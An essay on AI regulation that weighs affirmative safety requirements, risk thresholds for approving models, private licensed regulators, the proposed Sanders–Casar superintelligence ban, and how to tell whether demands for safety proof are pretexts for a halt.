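In the debate, Ball described two imaginary panels that show what he feared from a regulator. The first was the Supreme Court, which would be asked only whether a model was likely to take over the world. He expected it to approve the model, though he still wouldn't support a law creating such a panel. The second was made up of union representatives and other interested parties, who would be asked whether a model would be good for the economy, cost jobs or be dangerous. He thought this panel might block a beneficial GPT-7.

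The panels differ both in who sits on them and in what they have to decide. If the two groups swapped questions, the union representatives would probably also vote that GPT-7 was unlikely to take over the world, unless they voted dishonestly to protect jobs. The justices have no jobs at stake, but they could easily split over whether the model would be good for the economy, because the question sets no limit on acceptable job losses.

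Ball's first question also makes approval very easy, because a justice who put the chance of a takeover at 40% would still have to vote that it wasn't likely. The next table shows how the typical member of each surveyed group would vote under different questions if they applied their group's median estimate to the model under review.

| Question | Superforecaster (0.38%) | AI expert (3%) | AI researcher (5%) | Safety researcher (30%) |
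|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a catastrophe more likely than not? | Release | Release | Release | Release |
| Is the risk below 10%? | Release | Release | Release | Block |
| Is the risk below 1%? | Release | Block | Block | Block |
| Is the risk below 1 in 100,000? | Block | Block | Block | Block |

The estimates are for AI in general over decades, so they are much too high for most single models, but the pattern would be the same with lower figures. Membership decides the result only when the threshold falls between the members' estimates, so it hardly matters when the threshold is very strict or very lenient. If the limit were 1 in 100,000, even Ball, who puts the risk of a takeover that kills large numbers of people at about 0.01% (1 in 10,000), would have to block a model that he thought carried all of that risk.

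So a critic who fears a panel of believers should look first at the question set in the statute. Tegmark suggested starting with a good quantitative case that a model won't overthrow the US government, which is narrow enough to exclude concerns about jobs. But he didn't say what number would be good enough, and based on the table's figures, that number could decide the outcome.

### How an agency might change its purpose

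Ball also argues, in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), that a narrow question would broaden. He uses California's SB 1047 as his template, and assumes that AI will eventually threaten the income of powerful groups and that regulators respond to political pressure.

In his example, the state creates an agency to prevent catastrophes, but it finds few catastrophic models and its staff have little to do. Meanwhile, parents start using AI to teach their children at home, and public schools lose pupils. The teachers' union and its allies in the legislature ask whether the models are biased or follow the state curriculum. The agency has no power over either question, but it regulates the same models and depends on those legislators for its budget. So its staff reopen the developer's safety paperwork and ask whether it gives "reasonable assurance". The state might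 then sue, and grateful legislators might give the agency more staff and wider powers.

In the debate, Ball called such a regulator a "cudgel" for groups that want to stop change. According to Wiblin's summary of their interview, Ball predicted that economic protection will drive AI policy more than long-term risk will.

Europe's ministers did something similar when they held up modified crops that their own scientists had cleared. Vague wording like "reasonable assurance" makes such delays easy, since an official can nearly always find fault with a safety case. But the incidents of 2026 make an idle agency unlikely for now. Threatened groups can also get protection without a frontier regulator. Illinois has banned AI mental-health services by statute, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* mentions. A reader of Ball's 2024 essay replied that if no agency exists when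 a scandal comes, politicians will panic and pass something broader and worse.

Ball now works for OpenAI, which such an agency would regulate. He published the argument well before he joined, so the job doesn't explain it, but critics count this kind of tie against safety researchers.

### Making the judges more accountable

A panel with members from several camps would deal with part of the second complaint, but a single appointment could still decide the outcome. Suppose five superforecasters and four safety researchers apply a 1% threshold and vote as in the table. The panel approves the model by five votes to four. If a safety researcher replaces one superforecaster, the panel refuses the same model on the same evidence. A mixed panel therefore works better if members publish their estimates, so that everyone can see when one appointment made the difference. The FDA's outside panels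 only advise, and one study found that the agency disagreed with 22% of their recommendations between 2008 and 2015.

Publishing the reasons for decisions would help with both complaints. Voters could see what level of risk officials had accepted, and a court could check whether officials had refused a model because of evidence about it or because of a general fear of AI. The main drawback is that someone might learn how to use a dangerous capability from a full account of it, so officials would have to show some details only to the court.

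Conflict-of-interest rules are harder to write. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests making evaluators sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off governing boards, and capping the proportion of such people on staff. But most expertise in frontier safety is inside the companies (Fortune, 2026), so strict rules would leave few qualified people. Drug regulators had an easier time because, as Carpenter and Ezell describe, the FDA drew on standards that outside researchers had developed, notably at the National Cancer Institute. AI has no comparable group of independent specialists yet.

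None of these rules deals with beliefs. At least 38% of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed gave a 10% chance or more to an outcome as bad as extinction, so a law barring anyone who thinks AI might kill everybody would bias the panel in the other direction.

Having elected politicians approve the threshold would answer the first complaint most directly. Congress could write it into the statute, or let an agency propose a number that takes effect only if both houses pass it and the president signs. Congress might then leave the threshold unchanged for too long, as it did with the Delaney Clause, which covered pesticide residues for 38 years. An expiry date would push Congress to vote again, but legislators would have to decide in advance whether models need approval if the threshold expires before they vote.

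### Private judges under public supervision

In a 2025 paper, Ball proposes a different way to choose the judges. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety and security standards. The commission's members would include the heads of relevant agencies and people appointed by Congress and the president. An AI company could choose one of these bodies and submit to a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue the company under ordinary injury law over harm that users caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

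Joining would be voluntary, and a company that stayed out could still release its models, so this isn't an affirmative safety requirement. A legislature could make it one by requiring a certificate before release. The argument that the requirement is a ban would then be weaker than under a single agency, because a developer refused by one body could apply to another.

Competition among private regulators would also weaken the charge that they share an ideology, since one that refused every model would soon have no clients. According to Ball, the American and British institutes had by most accounts hired able staff. He doubts that Congress would pay for a good regulator, but expects philanthropists to fund private ones generously. But many of the philanthropists interested in AI safety are the donors critics already complain about.

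Companies may choose the most lenient judge. Ball answers that the commission can revoke a negligent body's license, which would remove legal protection from all its clients at once. A careful company would then avoid a lax body for fear of what the other clients might do. But punishing every client also makes the penalty hard to use. If three of the five leading companies share one body, revoking its license punishes two that may have done nothing wrong, and the commission would face heavy pressure not to act. Credit-rating agencies are a discouraging example. They competed for business, were paid by the issuers of securities, and had recognition from a federal agency. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

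Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) uses the phrase "illusions of independence" in discussing bodies like these. Readers of a later essay by Ball on Hyperdimensional raised the related problem that an auditor who checks a company against its own safety framework learns only whether the company keeps its promises. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers a single industry-led body modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. A single body would stop companies from seeking out a lenient judge, but it would also bring back the monopoly that Ball wants to avoid.

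Ball's plan does less to address the complaint about unelected officials. The commission would license private bodies for their technical ability and have no broad power to make rules, so those bodies, which would be even less accountable to voters than an agency is, would choose how much risk to accept. Ball keeps the commission's powers narrow to prevent the kind of political interference he described in 2024. A legislature could keep that protection and still choose the level of risk by putting the threshold in the statute and letting the private bodies compete over how to measure it.

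## What open calls to halt AI show about motives

Some people who want developers to prove that AI is safe have also publicly called for AI development to stop. Critics infer that the demand for proof is a pretext. On this view, advocates know that voters might reject a halt, so they ask for evidence they expect nobody to produce.

Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, came close to making this charge in October 2025. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Krishnan endorsed Dean Ball's criticism of the Statement on Superintelligence and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post was more direct, asking whether fire, the printing press or cars had ever met the Statement's two conditions and saying the conditions looked like "an excuse to just stomp on" AI more or less forever.

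Mowshowitz objected that refusing to build superintelligence is very different from stopping all AI, particularly for someone like Krishnan, who doesn't expect superintelligence any time soon. The Statement's introduction also praises AI tools. Krishnan's label fits some of the detailed plans better. The plan by Scher and colleagues would leave existing models in use but forbid anyone to train even new models that are well behind the frontier.

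Mowshowitz also describes how one call for a halt can be held against people who never made it. He declined to sign the 2023 pause letter but was glad it existed. He now thinks he was wrong, because opponents have spent years using the letter to claim that anyone who worries about advanced AI must have wanted that pause. He says that claim is usually false.

### Who wants what

Open calls to halt AI are evidence of the motives behind proof requirements only to the extent that the same people make both demands. The published positions of those who want a halt and those who want proof differ mainly in the conditions for lifting the restriction.

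| Position | Who has taken it | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Senator Bernie Sanders; Representatives Greg Casar and Yassamin Ansari; the protest group Stop AI | Only a repeal |
| Halt until conditions are met | The Statement's signatories; Scher and colleagues; the campaign group PauseAI | Scientific agreement that AI is controllable, and for some also public support |
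| Approval rules that models can pass | Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler; *Certified Safe*; Max Tegmark in his debate with Ball | The developer's own evidence |

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, barely count among those who want a conditional halt. On the book's website, *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* says nobody, whether a company or a government, should build superintelligence "at least in anything like today's world".

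Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal are closer to the supporters of approval rules. Their 2025 bill would fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing an advanced system without complying with a federal testing program, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

Several people have supported both bans and approval rules. Tegmark signed the Statement, told reporters that experts wanted a ban, and a month later defended an "FDA for AI". Akash Wasil argued for approval rules in April 2023, helped write a plan later that year to forbid companies from training the most powerful models, and returned to approval rules in 2024 with *Affirmative safety*. Miotti, his coauthor on the 2023 plan, now wants governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026).

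Sanders's March bill, U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would have paused construction only until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. By September he wanted a permanent ban. Elon Musk, by contrast, signed the pause letter in March 2023 but launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

Wasil and Tegmark have each backed both a halt and an approval rule, which gives critics some reason to ask which one they really want. A simple explanation that involves no deception is that they want approval rules for most models and a halt for the most dangerous ones, as Wasil's 2023 plan proposes.

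The difference between a permanent ban and a conditional one also matters less to supporters than it might seem. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed Sanders's permanent ban, said it would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

The line mattered a great deal to Ball, and Daniel Kokotajlo was surprised that Ball objected to the "until" clause rather than to a plain "never". Kokotajlo had taken the clause for a compromise when he signed the Statement, so his surprise is weak evidence that at least one signatory meant the condition sincerely. A critic might say, though, that someone using the condition as a pretext would also add words to make a ban more appealing.

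### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, contains an open ban, a pause and an approval regime.

The permanent ban covers AI that exceeds human abilities "across most domains" or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Evidence of safety would not lift it. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that "match" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Sponsors who wanted to stop as much AI as possible would have preferred the earlier version, though they may have dropped it just to win votes.

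The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same figure Anthropic's framework uses. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, companies couldn't train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or release any they hadn't already released. Stan (2026) writes in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

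As with California's nuclear law, no developer could make that happen, however safe its model was. Congress could keep the pause going for years by refusing to fund the department, without voting for a long pause.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This is ordinary approval regulation. Casar defended it by saying that letting companies rely on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry". He also said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

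The bill's clause on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" looks most like a disguised ban. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems with these characteristics, which include the capacity to help design chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Anthropic already treats Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons, and nearly any capable chatbot can deceive someone. Read literally, the clause could therefore ban models that people use every day.

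The department might read it less strictly. Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign, and the sponsors' summary says the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. So a company might be able to keep its model by fixing it. But a voter who heard only the bill's title would not expect it to affect today's chatbots.

### What the open ban says about disguise

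Sen. Bernie Sanders has openly called for a ban on superintelligence, so his bill is not a ban in disguise, whatever its merits. In his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he said the bill was meant "to immediately pause the development of increasingly powerful AI" and ban systems that humanity can't fully control.

Sanders's bill is also some evidence about other advocates' motives. If a senator can openly propose a ban, people who share his aim have less need to hide it behind a demand for proof. But openly proposing a ban can make it harder to win support. When Sanders introduced the bill, the Los Angeles Times said it was unlikely to pass Congress, and the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". Someone who wanted a ban and cared less about honesty would have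 had a good reason to ask for proof instead.

That reason may be getting weaker. Democrats will control Congress from January, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive the bill then. Ansari wants a pause, regulation and a superintelligence ban at the top of her party's agenda. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that these are separate requests. A legislator could vote for the approval regime and against the ban, and it would be wrong to call that a vote to stop AI.

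The approval regime gives critics more to worry about because Sanders is concerned about jobs and the power of a few companies, as TechRadar mentions, as well as catastrophe. A president who shared those concerns might choose a head of the new department who would refuse safe models because they would put people out of work, much as Ball predicted.

Sanders's office also used the companies' own words against them, quoting Meta as saying it would "stop development", and OpenAI as saying it would "halt further development", if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely. The office's earlier release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if everyone else paused too, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Hardly anyone thinks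 these men secretly want to end AI, so being willing to halt under some conditions isn't enough to show that someone's demand for evidence is a pretext.

### What a motive can predict

People who openly call for a halt to AI may also support requiring developers to prove their systems are safe. Their support doesn't make that requirement a ban or affect its merits. But if one of them is put in charge of enforcing it, developers have reason to worry about how that person will interpret "safe".

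An official's motives are more worrying when the law leaves more to her judgment. Under the numerical rule that Tern started with, its 30,000 clean tasks are enough even if everyone who wrote the rule wanted AI stopped, as long as officials accept that the tasks resemble real use. If the law requires only "reasonable assurance", an official could refuse Tern because she wants a halt or approve it because she wants faster progress, and cite the same words either way.

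Motives can also influence the choice of limit. A drafter who wanted a halt could set it at 1 in 100,000, knowing that Tern would fail. But Wasil and colleagues suggested that limit for some of the risks they discussed, and someone who sincerely gives great weight to future generations could defend it. A critic who knows the drafter's motive might have reason to check the limit carefully, but would still have to show that it is too strict.

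A public call for a halt is also fairly weak evidence of pretext. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 advocates of proof requirements would reject any evidence, while the other 80 would accept good evidence. All 20 have called for a halt, and so have 30 of the 80, who want one only until the evidence exists. Learning that an advocate has called for a halt then raises the chance of pretext from 20% to 40%. Now suppose that 16 of those 20, but only 6 of those 30, refuse to say what evidence would satisfy them. If an advocate has called for a halt and also refuses to name any evidence, the chance of pretext is 73%. The refusal raises the chance so much because sincere advocates have less reason to refuse.

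### How courts look for a hidden purpose

Judges have dealt with similar accusations, and they are reluctant to search for a legislature's real motive. Power companies challenging California's nuclear law argued that the state was really worried about safety, which would have invalidated the law because only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. California said its concern was economic, since without a way to dispose of waste, reactors might become unpredictably expensive or have to shut down. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983.

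The Court accepted California's stated reason. It said that legislators who vote for the same law do not necessarily share the same motive. It also thought that inquiring into motive would be pointless, since California could have stopped new reactors anyway by refusing permits one at a time on economic grounds. Courts would probably give critics of an AI statute the same answer. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition with mixed motives, in which people who don't fear losing control of AI might support a halt because of mass unemployment.

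Courts examine officials' motives more closely. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court considered why Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the census. Ross said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department declined. The Court found, by five votes to four, that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back.

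Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials may arrive with a policy in mind and ask lawyers to find support for it, and that a court can't reject a stated reason just because officials also had unstated ones. Ross lost because his stated reason didn't match what he had done. An AI regulator who had signed the Statement could therefore still lawfully refuse to approve a model, as long as the evidence about the model explained the refusal.

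The World Trade Organization (WTO) relies even less on officials' intentions. Its rules let countries restrict imports to protect health but forbid "a disguised restriction" on trade. In 1998 its Appellate Body ruled on Australia's ban on fresh salmon from Canada, which Australia defended as protection against fish diseases. Australia was much more lenient about bait herring and live ornamental fish, which posed at least as great a risk. It had no proper risk assessment. A 1995 draft report had recommended allowing the salmon under certain conditions, but the final report in 1996 reversed this without a good explanation. Australia also had no comparable controls on moving salmon within the country. The Appellate Body concluded from these facts together that the ban was a disguised restriction.

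### Signs of a pretext in AI rules

These cases suggest signs that a critic could look for. Each could have an innocent explanation, so several together are much more convincing than one.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Advocates won't name any evidence that would suffice | The research needed to specify it hasn't been done |
| Officials add a condition after a developer has met the existing ones | Testers have discovered a new danger |
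| Officials won't discuss other ways to meet their stated concern | They have already tried those ways |
| The rule blocks research that could supply the proof | The research is itself dangerous |
| The rule is much stricter for one system than for an equally risky one | The systems differ in ways that matter |

Most of the proposals do fairly well on the first sign. Wasil and colleagues named thresholds and four kinds of evidence, and Miotti suggested specific tests for his middle tier. The Statement is vaguer. When Ball complained that it didn't specify how a ban would work, Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that child labor rules are far easier to put into practice. Tegmark's reply is a fair defense of a one-sentence appeal, but it would be a poor defense of a statute, because a company has to know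 what to submit.

The Sanders–Casar pause does worse on research. If companies can't modify or fine-tune a covered system, they can't use those methods to make it safer, unless the law makes an exception. Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research, but they openly explain that better algorithms would undermine the halt, and they want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible. A critic who suspects the pause is a pretext could test this by asking its sponsors to exempt supervised safety work.

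The signs about officials can't be checked until a regulator exists. Advocates could make that check easier by publishing now which test results would lead them to support a model's release. If a developer then produced those results and the same advocates still opposed the release, they would have to explain what had changed.
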